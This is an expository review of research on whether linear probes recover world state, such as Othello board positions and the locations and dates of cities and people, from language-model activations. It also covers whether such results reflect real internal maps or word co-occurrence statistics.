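# Linear representations of world state in web-trained language models, and how they change with model size

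## Linear probes and the Othello result used as the standard of comparison

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Researchers have found that a very simple calculation on the numbers inside such a model can often recover facts about the world the text describes, even though the model was not explicitly trained to represent them. These facts include where a city is, when a person died, how large a population is, and sometimes where things are at a given point in a story. Such facts make up the world state of a text. For a record of a game, the world state is the position of the pieces on the board.

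Researchers disagree about what these recoveries show. Some think the models have learned something like a map and a timeline. Others think the probe mostly picks up which words tend to occur near each other, since the words near a place name already reveal a good deal about where the place is. A third group thinks models keep partial states that are good enough for the task at hand but otherwise incomplete.

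Much of this argument relies on Othello-GPT, a small game-trained model, meaning one that learned from scratch using only records of moves. Researchers can read the board out of it almost perfectly. The evidence is much less clear for web-trained models, which learn from broad text mostly taken from the web, and most of it comes from small and medium models with public weights, such as Pythia and Llama-2. Othello-GPT therefore serves as the standard of comparison, and it helps to know exactly what researchers measured in it and how.

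### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or single moves in a model trained on games. It looks up a vector for each token, a list of a few hundred to several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. All the models here are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) updates the vector at each position separately.

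Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so if $x^l$ is the vector that layer $l$ receives at some position, the layer computes

$$x^{mid} = x^l + \sum_h \text{Attention}_h, \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{mid} + \text{MLP}(x^{mid}).$$

This running sum is called the residual stream, and a token's activation at a given layer is the value of the residual stream at that point. The activation is a vector with 512 entries in Othello-GPT and between 4,096 and 8,192 in the Llama-2 models. After the last layer, a linear step turns the vector into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the tenth move of a game depends only on the first ten moves.

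### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a linear regression or a linear classifier that a researcher fits to a model's activations in order to predict some known quantity. The model itself stays frozen. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used the standard recipe on Llama-2. They ran the name of each place through the model, saved the activation at the last token of the name, and stacked these activations into a matrix $A$ with one row per place. A second matrix $Y$ held the true latitudes and longitudes. Ridge regression then picks the weights

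$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y.$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, which keeps a probe with thousands of free parameters from fitting noise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, testing candidate values on points left out of the fit.

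For a new place, the predicted latitude is a weighted sum of the entries in its activation. The probe applies no thresholds and never multiplies one entry by another. It is deliberately this simple so that, if it can recover a quantity, the model must already have done the hard part of computing it. Later layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they could pick up the same quantity just as easily.

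Researchers score a probe on examples outside the ones they fitted it to. The usual measure for a continuous target is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, one that does only as well as always guessing the mean has an R² of 0, and one that does worse has a negative R². An R² of 0.75 means that the squared error is a quarter of the variance, so the typical error is about half the typical spread of the data, which can still be a long distance for locations on a globe.

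An error of 500 km is serious for a city on the East Coast of the United States but minor for one in Siberia, where there are few other places nearby to confuse it with. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also report proximity error, the fraction of entities whose predicted positions are closer to an entity's true position than its own prediction is. Chance level is 0.5. For example, if a test set has a thousand places and the predictions for sixty others are closer to the real Lyon than the prediction for Lyon is, Lyon's proximity error is 0.06.

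When the target is a category, the probe produces one score per category, and its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy means little unless the reader knows how common each category is, because a probe that always predicts "empty" for every square on an Othello board is right more than half the time.

### What a good score leaves open

A high score shows only that a linear readout can recover the information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) lists three known reasons for caution: a flexible probe can learn the task by itself, probes can reach high accuracy even on networks with random weights, and the model may not use what the probe decodes.

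Gurnee and Tegmark give an example of how a probe can supply the structure it seems to find. Suppose a model has one direction in its activations for each country, active only when a place is in that country, and represents nothing else about location. A linear probe can weight each country's direction by the latitude of that country's centre and sum the results. It will then predict the central latitude of the country for every town in it, which is accurate enough for a high-quality latitude probe. The model itself represents only which country each place is in, and the information about where the countries lie on the globe comes from the labels the researcher used to fit the probe.

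A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. The residual stream is wide and every layer adds to it, so some of what accumulates there will be a by-product of other computations or a trace of the input that no later layer reads. Because a probe only detects correlation, it cannot distinguish this information from a quantity on which the next prediction depends. To separate them, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model's output changes in the way the probe's reading implies. The Othello work became a standard of comparison largely because it included this test, with a known board state that could be checked square by square.

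### A model trained on lists of moves

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, and black moves first. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and every trapped disc flips. Lines can run in any of eight directions, so one move can change the colour of discs on the far side of the board. A player with no legal move passes.

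Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose Othello because its rules are simple but it has far too many possible games to memorise. They trained an eight-layer transformer, with eight attention heads per layer, on 20 million games in which both sides picked legal moves at random. The model received each game as a sequence of moves, using a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The input did not show the board or the colours of the discs. The vectors for the squares started out random, so the model had to learn any geometry it needed, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4.

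The trained model's top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Li and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the network had memorized the games. They trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of black's four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data. That copy's top-ranked move was still illegal in only 0.02% of cases.

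They then used probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activation after the latest move. Linear probes did poorly. Their best error rate on any layer was 20.4%, only about six points better than the 26.7% they achieved on a network with random weights. A slightly more flexible probe, an MLP with a single hidden layer, had an error rate of just 1.7% at the seventh layer.

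The comparison with the random network suggests that the flexible probe relied on something in the trained activations and wasn't just working out the board for itself. A random network's activations also carry some information about which moves have occurred, but the same probe's error on them was never lower than 25.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT does represent the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way."

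### Mine and theirs

Less than a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned this conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the network that Li and colleagues had released, but labelled each square as mine, theirs or empty for the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. Linear probes on this network reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

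The result has held up well. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own models and got nearly the same figures at each layer. In 2026, Garg repeated the test with both labellings on the released network, using far less probe data. Linear probes were 74.5% accurate with black/white labels and 98.6% accurate with mine/theirs labels. The mine/theirs result also holds up better when compared with what can be inferred from the move list alone.

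The table below shows the percentage of squares that each probe classifies correctly. The two columns next to the layer number are accuracies calculated from the error rates of Li and colleagues, and the two on the right are from the eight-layer model of Hazineh and colleagues.

| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
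|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

Why should relabelling matter so much, when anyone who can see whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions without effort? The reason is a small piece of algebra. Take a square with a disc on it. Let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let $c$ be the colour of the disc, +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

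$$c = m \times t.$$

A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is to move. Otherwise it is white.

Now suppose the activation holds $m$ and $t$ as two separate quantities. A linear probe for colour can only compute $am + bt + k$, with fixed $a$, $b$ and $k$, and the result must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require $a + b + k > 0$ and $-a - b + k > 0$, and adding them gives $k > 0$. The two white cases require $a - b + k < 0$ and $-a + b + k < 0$, and adding them gives $k < 0$, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. When the four cases are equally common, the best a regression can do is set $a$ and $b$ to zero, which gives the same output for every disc. The direction that means "black" at one move means "white" at the next, so the two cancel when a probe is fitted across all moves.

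A probe with one hidden layer can compute the product $m \times t$. Since $m$ and $t$ are each plus or minus one, $m \times t = |m + t| - 1$, and two hidden units of the kind used in the nonlinear probes can compute the absolute value. The model therefore only needs to represent $m$ and $t$ for those probes to succeed.

The algebra also explains why linear probes for black and white plateau near 76% accuracy in the earlier results. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or roughly 76%. Othello-GPT could in principle have stored colour as a further direction, but apparently it does not, since a linear probe would have found that direction.

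A model that only has to predict legal Othello moves can ignore whether a disc is black or white, because the legal moves stay the same if one swaps the colour of every disc and also swaps whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, with the player switching at each step of the game. In the third and fourth layers of the model that Hazineh and colleagues trained, nearly every head is of this type. Because the players alternate, such a head can sort moves by whether they lie an odd or an even number of steps back. Passes break the alternation, and the move list does not mark them. Consistent with this, Garg found that 98.67% of predictions were legal right after a pass, compared with 99.94% over all positions.

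Empty squares are easy to track because a square stops being empty once its name appears in the list of moves. A linear probe trained by Nanda and colleagues separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step. Flips are much harder to track. A transformer with eight layers cannot replay up to 60 moves one by one and update the board after each, as a program would. It has to compute the current board at every point of the game in a fixed number of steps. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can also identify which discs the latest move has flipped, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed flips against false alarms) of about 97% at its best layer. How the layers combine this information into a full board is only partly understood.

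### Editing the board

The evidence so far is correlational. To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probes recover, Li and colleagues chose one disc in a game in progress and altered the model's activations until their probe classified it as the opposite colour. They then let the model finish its computation and looked at the moves it predicted. These moves should be legal on the altered board if the model uses the board in its activations to make predictions, and legal in the real game if it does not.

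The method borrows the machinery of training. Fitting a probe means adjusting its weights to reduce its error on the true board. Here the researchers kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation $x$ to reduce the error on a board $B'$ of their choosing:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $p$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ its error and $\alpha$ the size of the step. They did this at the latest move only, starting at a middle layer and repeating it at each layer after that, because later layers would otherwise bring back information from the unedited board.

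To measure whether an edit succeeded, the test takes the model's $N$ highest-ranked moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counts the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test cases, this count averaged 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 6% of the edited boards can have had any error.

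A second set of 1,000 cases provides stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose edits that produce boards no sequence of legal moves can reach, so the training data could not have taught the model what to play on them. The average error count fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A table of remembered sequences could not produce this result, so some part of the later layers must compute the legal moves from the board, even when the board is impossible.

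With the right labels, the edit becomes very simple. Nanda and colleagues dropped the gradient steps and turned one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as far as with the gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction instead erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. They treat these results as confirmation that the model uses the directions their probes found. This seems right, because a direction that was merely correlated with the board would be unlikely to steer the model.

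Hazineh and colleagues edited the model's board representation one layer at a time and compared the resulting predictions with those for the board they were trying to imitate. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and in the earlier part of the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, even though linear probes are close to their peak accuracy there. Presumably the model has already chosen its move by then, and the board state remains in the residual stream but is no longer used.

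Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models. Even a model with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from single-layer models about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer model, but editing the board in a single-layer model did not change the predicted moves to match. This makes sense, because only the final linear step comes after that layer, and a linear step cannot check which discs stand between which others. A model with four layers and one head already behaved much like the eight-layer model. The board can therefore be read from models too shallow to use it, which probing alone would not have shown.

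### How orderly the model really is

Othello-GPT is less orderly than a program that updates a board and then looks up the rules, and this is clearest late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move on, the model often arrives at the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one at which the whole board becomes readable. Probe accuracy also drops late in the game. They guess that simpler shortcuts suffice once few squares are left, since most of those squares are then legal anyway. The model still uses the board, because edits after move 30 continued to work, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without an edit. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measures the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, a stricter test than looking at its first choice. This probability stays low for most of the game and rises to 7.1% by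 move 58.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe each MLP neuron with a short decision tree over the squares of the board. In layer 5, this worked for 913 of 2,048 neurons (an R² above 0.7). Many of these respond to one specific pattern that makes one specific move legal, and switching them off hurts the model's predictions along that pattern several times more than along others. The trees don't describe the remaining neurons well. So even in OthelloGPT, where the board can be read out cleanly, the underlying computation is partly a collection of local rules and partly unexplained.

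Training data matter too. The Othello result people cite is for the model trained on random games. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 112,000 championship games, in which people play to win. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best nonlinear probes got about 9.4% of the squares wrong. Vafa and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, later found that a championship-trained model can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

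The Othello model was trained under nearly ideal conditions. It has 25 million parameters, only one task, and 20 million games to learn from. Any square can determine whether the next move is legal, so errors about the board directly worsen its predictions. It also has ample room to represent the board, since distinguishing three states takes two directions per square, or 128 for the whole board, which is a quarter of the width of its residual stream. A web-trained model that encounters an Othello game, or a city, among trillions of words of other text is under far less pressure to represent it accurately, so it would not be surprising if it did worse. The comparison is still useful because it separates several achievements that are often grouped together as "world models".

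An encoding of world state is clean, by the standard that Othello-GPT sets, if it has four properties:

- Nearly the whole state is recoverable. In Othello this means the right answer on about 99% of all squares, including the colours of the discs, where a probe that only spots empty squares would stall at about 76%.
- The readout is linear. A weighted sum of the activation suffices, though the researcher may first have to find the labels under which it does, as with mine and theirs.
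- The encoding follows every move. One fixed probe gives the current board after each move, with distant flips included, and does not merely report where discs first landed.
- Editing it changes behaviour. When researchers alter the encoded state, the model's predictions shift to the ones that fit the altered state, even if that state could never have come up in training.

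## The view that language models learn a map and a timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of web-trained models. They weigh two accounts of what such a model learns. On the first, it learns a mass of correlations but no coherent picture of whatever produced the text. On the second, compressing so much text pushes it toward a more compact representation, in which places have positions and events have dates. In the version presented at ICLR 2024, they argue for the second account and conclude that these models have the "basic ingredients of a world model."

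### Six lists of names

Earlier researchers had recovered rough geography from text, but mostly for a few hundred well-known cities. Gurnee and Tegmark built six much larger datasets at different scales:

- World: 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The article on each place had at least 5,000 views over three years.
- United States: 29,997 cities, counties, zip codes, colleges and landmarks.
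- New York City: 19,838 schools, churches, bridges, stations and housing projects from the city's own records.
- Historical figures: 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, limited to the 350 most famous in each decade.
- Entertainment: 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020.
- Headlines: 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

The probe predicts latitude and longitude for places, and a date of death, release or publication for everything else. Its input is the model's activation at the last token of each name. In the basic setup, the model receives only the name.

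Gurnee and Tegmark took some care to keep names from giving away the answer. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so they rewrote these in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing the state's own token. The word "Iowa" is still in the input, though, and attention can carry its information to later tokens. They also put all works by the same artist, and all buildings in the same complex, on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. The data are still biased towards the English-speaking world because the names come from English Wikipedia, and the United Kingdom contributes far more railway stations than any other country.

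### How much a linear probe recovers

The table gives R² for the largest model, Llama-2-70B, at 60% of its depth. The nonlinear probe is an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 neurons.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Entertainment | 0.885 | 0.884 |
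| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.911 means that the typical error is about 30% of the typical spread of the data. The scores rise through the first half of the layers and then level off, and larger models score higher. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, got nearly the same scores from Llama-2-7B as Gurnee and Tegmark had reported, with 0.87 against their 0.88 for world places and 0.78 against their 0.79 for years of death.

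Not everyone found this surprising, and the newsletter article *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* points out that much older models already encoded geographic relationships. Gurnee and Tegmark had already noted that the earlier correlations were fairly weak and the models small. The largest model in the study closest to theirs had 345 million parameters.

New York is the clear failure. Its R² of 0.359 means the typical error is 80% of the spread, so the model has at best a faint map of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this, because few people write about places like the Borden Avenue Bridge. Small newer models don't seem to have good city maps either. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) queried gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B about locations in Los Angeles, clustered the resulting activations and plotted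 the clusters on a map. Before any extra training, the clusters were scattered almost at random. Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark's test, this one starts from a location instead of a name, so a model could do badly on it and still link a well-known street to the right neighbourhood.

In Othello, the large gap between linear and nonlinear probes arose because the labels did not match the model's encoding. Here, the nonlinear probe beats the linear one by at most 0.015 and does worse on three of the six datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least in a form that a linear probe can decode.

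Gurnee and Tegmark then varied the text in front of the names. The text after a place name could concern anything about the place, so training should favour an activation that already contains its location, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The results mostly fit this, though how well a probe could read the location depended on the context. Asking Llama-2-70B for the latitude and longitude of a place made little or no difference to the score, and neither did a hint that the place was in the United States or New York. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than they expected. Writing the names in capitals also lowered them, though less, presumably because it breaks familiar names into unfamiliar tokens. For headlines, adding a period and probing that token clearly improved the scores, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model uses periods to store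 a summary of the preceding sentence.

### Whether the probe supplies the geography

The high scores don't rule out Gurnee and Tegmark's own objection that the model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn where each country is. Barenholtz calculated that using the average coordinates of a place's true country as the prediction gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than the results for Llama-2-70B.

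A held-out block test can separate some of the possibilities, and a little algebra shows how. Suppose the activation for a place in country $c$ is just a direction $u_c$, at right angles to the directions for all other countries. The probe predicts

$$\hat y = b + w \cdot u_c,$$

where $b$ is a constant. If the training data include country $c$, the fit can set $w \cdot u_c$ to the country's average latitude minus $b$, and every town in the country gets roughly the right answer. Now remove every place in France from the training data. No remaining activation contains $u_{\text{France}}$, so the value of $w \cdot u_{\text{France}}$ has no effect on the training error, and the penalty on large weights pushes it to zero. The probe then predicts $b$ for every town in France. On a map, they would all land on one point somewhere in the middle of the training data, and the same would happen to any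 other country left out.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test by leaving out one country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year at a time. They also ran a version that leaves out a type of entity, because a probe might combine one direction for the latitude of cities with an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes. If so, it should fail on lakes when trained only on other kinds of place. The table shows the average proximity error for Llama-2-70B (lower is better, and chance is 0.5).

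| Dataset | Block left out | Error, block included | Error, block left out | Error, type included | Error, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
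| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

For world places, leaving out the country more than doubles the error, to 0.164, which is still far better than chance. In the plotted predictions, the towns of a missing country have the wrong absolute position but lie in the correct relative direction, judged by the angle between the country's true centre and its predicted one, rather than piling up in the middle. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the probe picks up features the model has learned, but memorizes how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees.

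They call this "weak evidence," which seems right, because the test counts against a model that has only a separate feature for each country, but not against one with a hierarchy of overlapping features that cross borders, such as "in the Alps" or "in western Europe". France would then share features with Spain and Germany, so a probe trained on places in Spain and Germany would put French towns in roughly the right direction.

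Leaving out a century barely changes the error for dates in this table, but this is an easy test. Almost every century has neighbours on both sides in the training data, so the probe only has to fill a gap. Barenholtz set a harder test for Llama-2-7B. He divided the historical figures by year of death into five blocks of equal size and left out each block in turn, and R² fell to 0.19. When he left out whole continents, the predicted coordinates were worse than guessing the mean. This shows that a probe fitted to part of the world can't be used to locate the rest. Relative position may still be preserved between continents, because R² can be low even when a map has the right arrangement in the wrong place.

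The probes did better in the tests that left out one entity type. The error rises only from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and does not change for historical figures, so the model seems to use much the same directions for different kinds of thing. The error rises more for entertainment, but the predicted order of works from the missing type stays close to the true order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the probe makes a constant error because songs, films and books have different typical dates.

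A linear probe on Llama-2-70B has 8,192 weights for each target, enough to memorize a good deal about individual places. As a last check, Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted probes to just a few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, which can be found without labels. This cuts the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As they added components, the probe put the entities in the right order much sooner than it predicted their coordinates or dates accurately. They read this as further evidence that the model orders things in space and time by itself, and that the probe needs the extra weights mainly to convert that order into degrees and years. The argument is reasonable but has the same gap as before, since a few components that separated continents or broad historical eras would also produce a good rough order.

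### A mesh of reference points

If the model does not store latitude and longitude as such, what does it store? Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that it uses a "discretized hierarchical mesh". The model would have a set of reference points at each of several scales and would represent a place as a mixture of the nearest ones. At a single scale, the activation for a place $x$ would be

$$a(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j(x)\, v_j,$$

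where $v_j$ is the direction for reference point $j$ and the weight $\alpha_j(x)$ is larger the closer $x$ is to that point. A linear probe then computes $\sum_j \alpha_j(x)\,(w \cdot v_j)$. If the weights add up to one and the probe has learned the latitude of each reference point as $w \cdot v_j$, the result is a weighted average of those latitudes. Dijon, for example, would come out between Paris and Lyon because its activation is partly Paris and partly Lyon. Finer scales would add corrections.

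This would explain the results for held-out countries rather well. A probe trained without French towns never learns the latitudes of reference points inside France, but the representations of many French towns would also include points across the border. The probe's predictions should then go in the right direction but miss the exact position, as they do. However, a hierarchy of on-or-off regional features would give a similar result. The two ideas differ in whether the weights change smoothly with distance, which the held-out block test does not measure.

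There is good evidence that a language model can build something like a mesh for another quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, places line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters are already on the line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve through about six dimensions, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 after an early layer. Ten features cover this curve, each responding to its own range of counts, and mixing the two or three that are active at any one time reproduces the curve closely. Replacing the activation for one count with that for another changed whether the model broke the line.

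A high linear score is therefore compatible with a curved encoding built from neighbouring reference points. This does not show that Llama-2 encodes places this way, but other work suggests that the model's timeline may not be straight. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) describes historical time in language models as a continuous curve. *The Other Mind* (2025), which tests ten models on year numbers, finds that early layers encode years by logarithmic distance and that deeper layers develop an encoding centred on a reference time. Both findings fit the idea that the probe has to convert the model's coordinates into ours.

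Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that coordinates in space and time are not a dynamic causal model of the world, which could be used to work out how a change in one thing affects another. They "conjecture, but do not show" that such a causal model is built on top of these coordinates. They offer some evidence that the language model uses what the probe finds, mainly individual neurons that track location or date. But their six datasets cover fixed facts, such as where cities are and when people died, so they don't test whether a web-trained model can update its encoding as the world changes, as an Othello model must after every move.

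### Ordering places and texts without a trained probe

The worry about what the probe adds would shrink if there were no trained probe. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, come close to this. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search, and had access only to that output vector. To make an axis for latitude, one picks a few pairs of places, each with one place $p_i$ far north and one place $q_i$ far south, and adds up the differences between their vectors:

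$$d = \sum_i (p_i - q_i).$$

The score of any other place is the cosine similarity between its vector and $d$, which measures how closely their directions match. Ranking places by this score gives a predicted order from south to north. The same method with early and late texts gives an order in time.

Feuerstein and colleagues tried this on the names of famous places with Google's text-embedding-004, using only two pairs for each axis. The correlation between the scores and the true values was 0.796 for latitude and 0.941 for longitude. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude. This means that about 81% and 90% of all pairs of places were in the right order. Some places had large errors. The method put the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas all over the world, or because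 "statue" and "liberty" are such common words.

I think this is the best available answer to the country-membership objection, though only for rough order. -->

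## The view that the map comes from which words occur together

Feuerstein and colleagues needed only a few example pairs to produce their rankings, so the rough order of places must already be in the vectors. On the second view, the order is there because people tend to mention neighbouring places together. Any system that records which words occur near each other will therefore end up with similar vectors for nearby cities. If that is enough to explain the probe results, a high R² shows that text contains geographic information, which nobody doubts, but is little evidence that a language model has formed a map of its own.

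### Maps from newspapers and a fantasy novel

This view predates today's language models. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together." Memphis, for example, should appear more often with Nashville than with Chicago. They used 50 of the largest US cities and samples of three to five million words from each of three mid-1990s newspapers.

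Their method, latent semantic analysis, starts by counting how often each word occurs in each paragraph. It compresses each word's counts to 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors even if they never share a paragraph. Louwerse and Zwaan measured the similarity of every pair of cities and then used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a plane so that similar ones are close together. Neither step used latitudes or longitudes. The table shows how well the two axes of the resulting map correlate with the true coordinates. The last column comes from a regression that compares the whole map with the true one.

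| Newspaper | Longitude | Latitude | Whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.607 | 0.322 | 0.529 |
| *New York Times* | 0.286 | 0.403 | 0.277 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.324 | 0.437 | 0.427 |

Even the best correlation, 0.607, accounts for only 37% of the variance in longitude, and the latitude correlation from the same newspaper accounts for about 10%. Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a sheet of paper, and the students' average positions had correlations above 0.8 for both longitude and latitude.

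Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, and this format alone could link cities in the same state. So Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the analysis on a collection of about a trillion words, counting only how often two city names appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the newspaper format or the compression step, although direct counting needed about 250,000 times as much text to show it.

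Population is even easier to recover. The number of times the *Wall Street Journal* named a city correlated at 0.847 with the city's population, compared with 0.507 for the students' guesses. A probe that recovers population may be detecting little more than how often a city's name appears.

Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, applied the idea to Middle-earth. The co-occurrence of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted their longitude and latitude on Tolkien's map. People who had read the texts placed the cities much like people who had memorized the map, but the word statistics predicted the readers' estimates better than the map learners'. A few novels are a tiny amount of text by the standards of this field. They may also be an easy case, because characters on a long journey reach places in geographical order,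 and the story names them in that order.

Neither study could recover the map's orientation. Multidimensional scaling finds axes along which cities differ but doesn't identify which end is north, so a map with east and west swapped would fit just as well. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022), which is about human cognitive maps, presents the missing orientation as a gap in the earlier work and claims "direct evidence" of its own that geographical maps do not strictly require any spatial computation. The gap matters less for language models, because a linear probe gets its orientation and scale from the labels used to fit it.

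Labels also make it possible to fit a probe to whatever combination of entries tracks latitude, ignoring other differences between cities. Louwerse and Zwaan instead looked for the axes along which the cities differ most in the text, and these can reflect things other than location. In their vectors, "New York" is very similar to "New Orleans", apparently because both contain the word "new". The weak correlations in the table therefore don't set an upper limit on how much geographic information word statistics contain.

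### Country facts in word vectors

Fitting a probe to word vectors recovers much more. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used vectors from word2vec, which learns one fixed vector per word by predicting the words around it. These static word embeddings were trained on a news corpus of 100 billion words. Gupta and colleagues fitted logistic regressions from the vectors to facts in Freebase, a structured database, and tested them on countries and cities left out of the fit.

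The score for a numeric attribute is the gap between each country's rank by predicted value and its rank by true value, as a share of the length of the list. Lower scores are better, and the baseline always predicts the average. The table shows some of the results for countries.

| Attribute | From word vectors | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
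| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Life expectancy | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| ISO country number | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Probes on the word vectors predicted location better than any other numeric attribute. They also did surprisingly well on telephone codes. Codes beginning with 2 mostly belong to Africa, those beginning with 3 to southern and eastern Europe, and those beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe, so a probe that can locate a country can also predict its code fairly well. ISO numbers roughly follow alphabetical order, which has nothing to do with how people write about a country, and the probes predicted them worse than the baseline did.

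Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to how word vectors are formed. A vector summarizes all the contexts in which a word occurs, so a country's vector reflects facts, such as wealth, that affect much of what people write about the country. A single sentence stating the country's ISO number has almost no effect on the vector. A good score on an attribute that follows from a country's region, such as its calling code, does not mean that the vectors contain that attribute.

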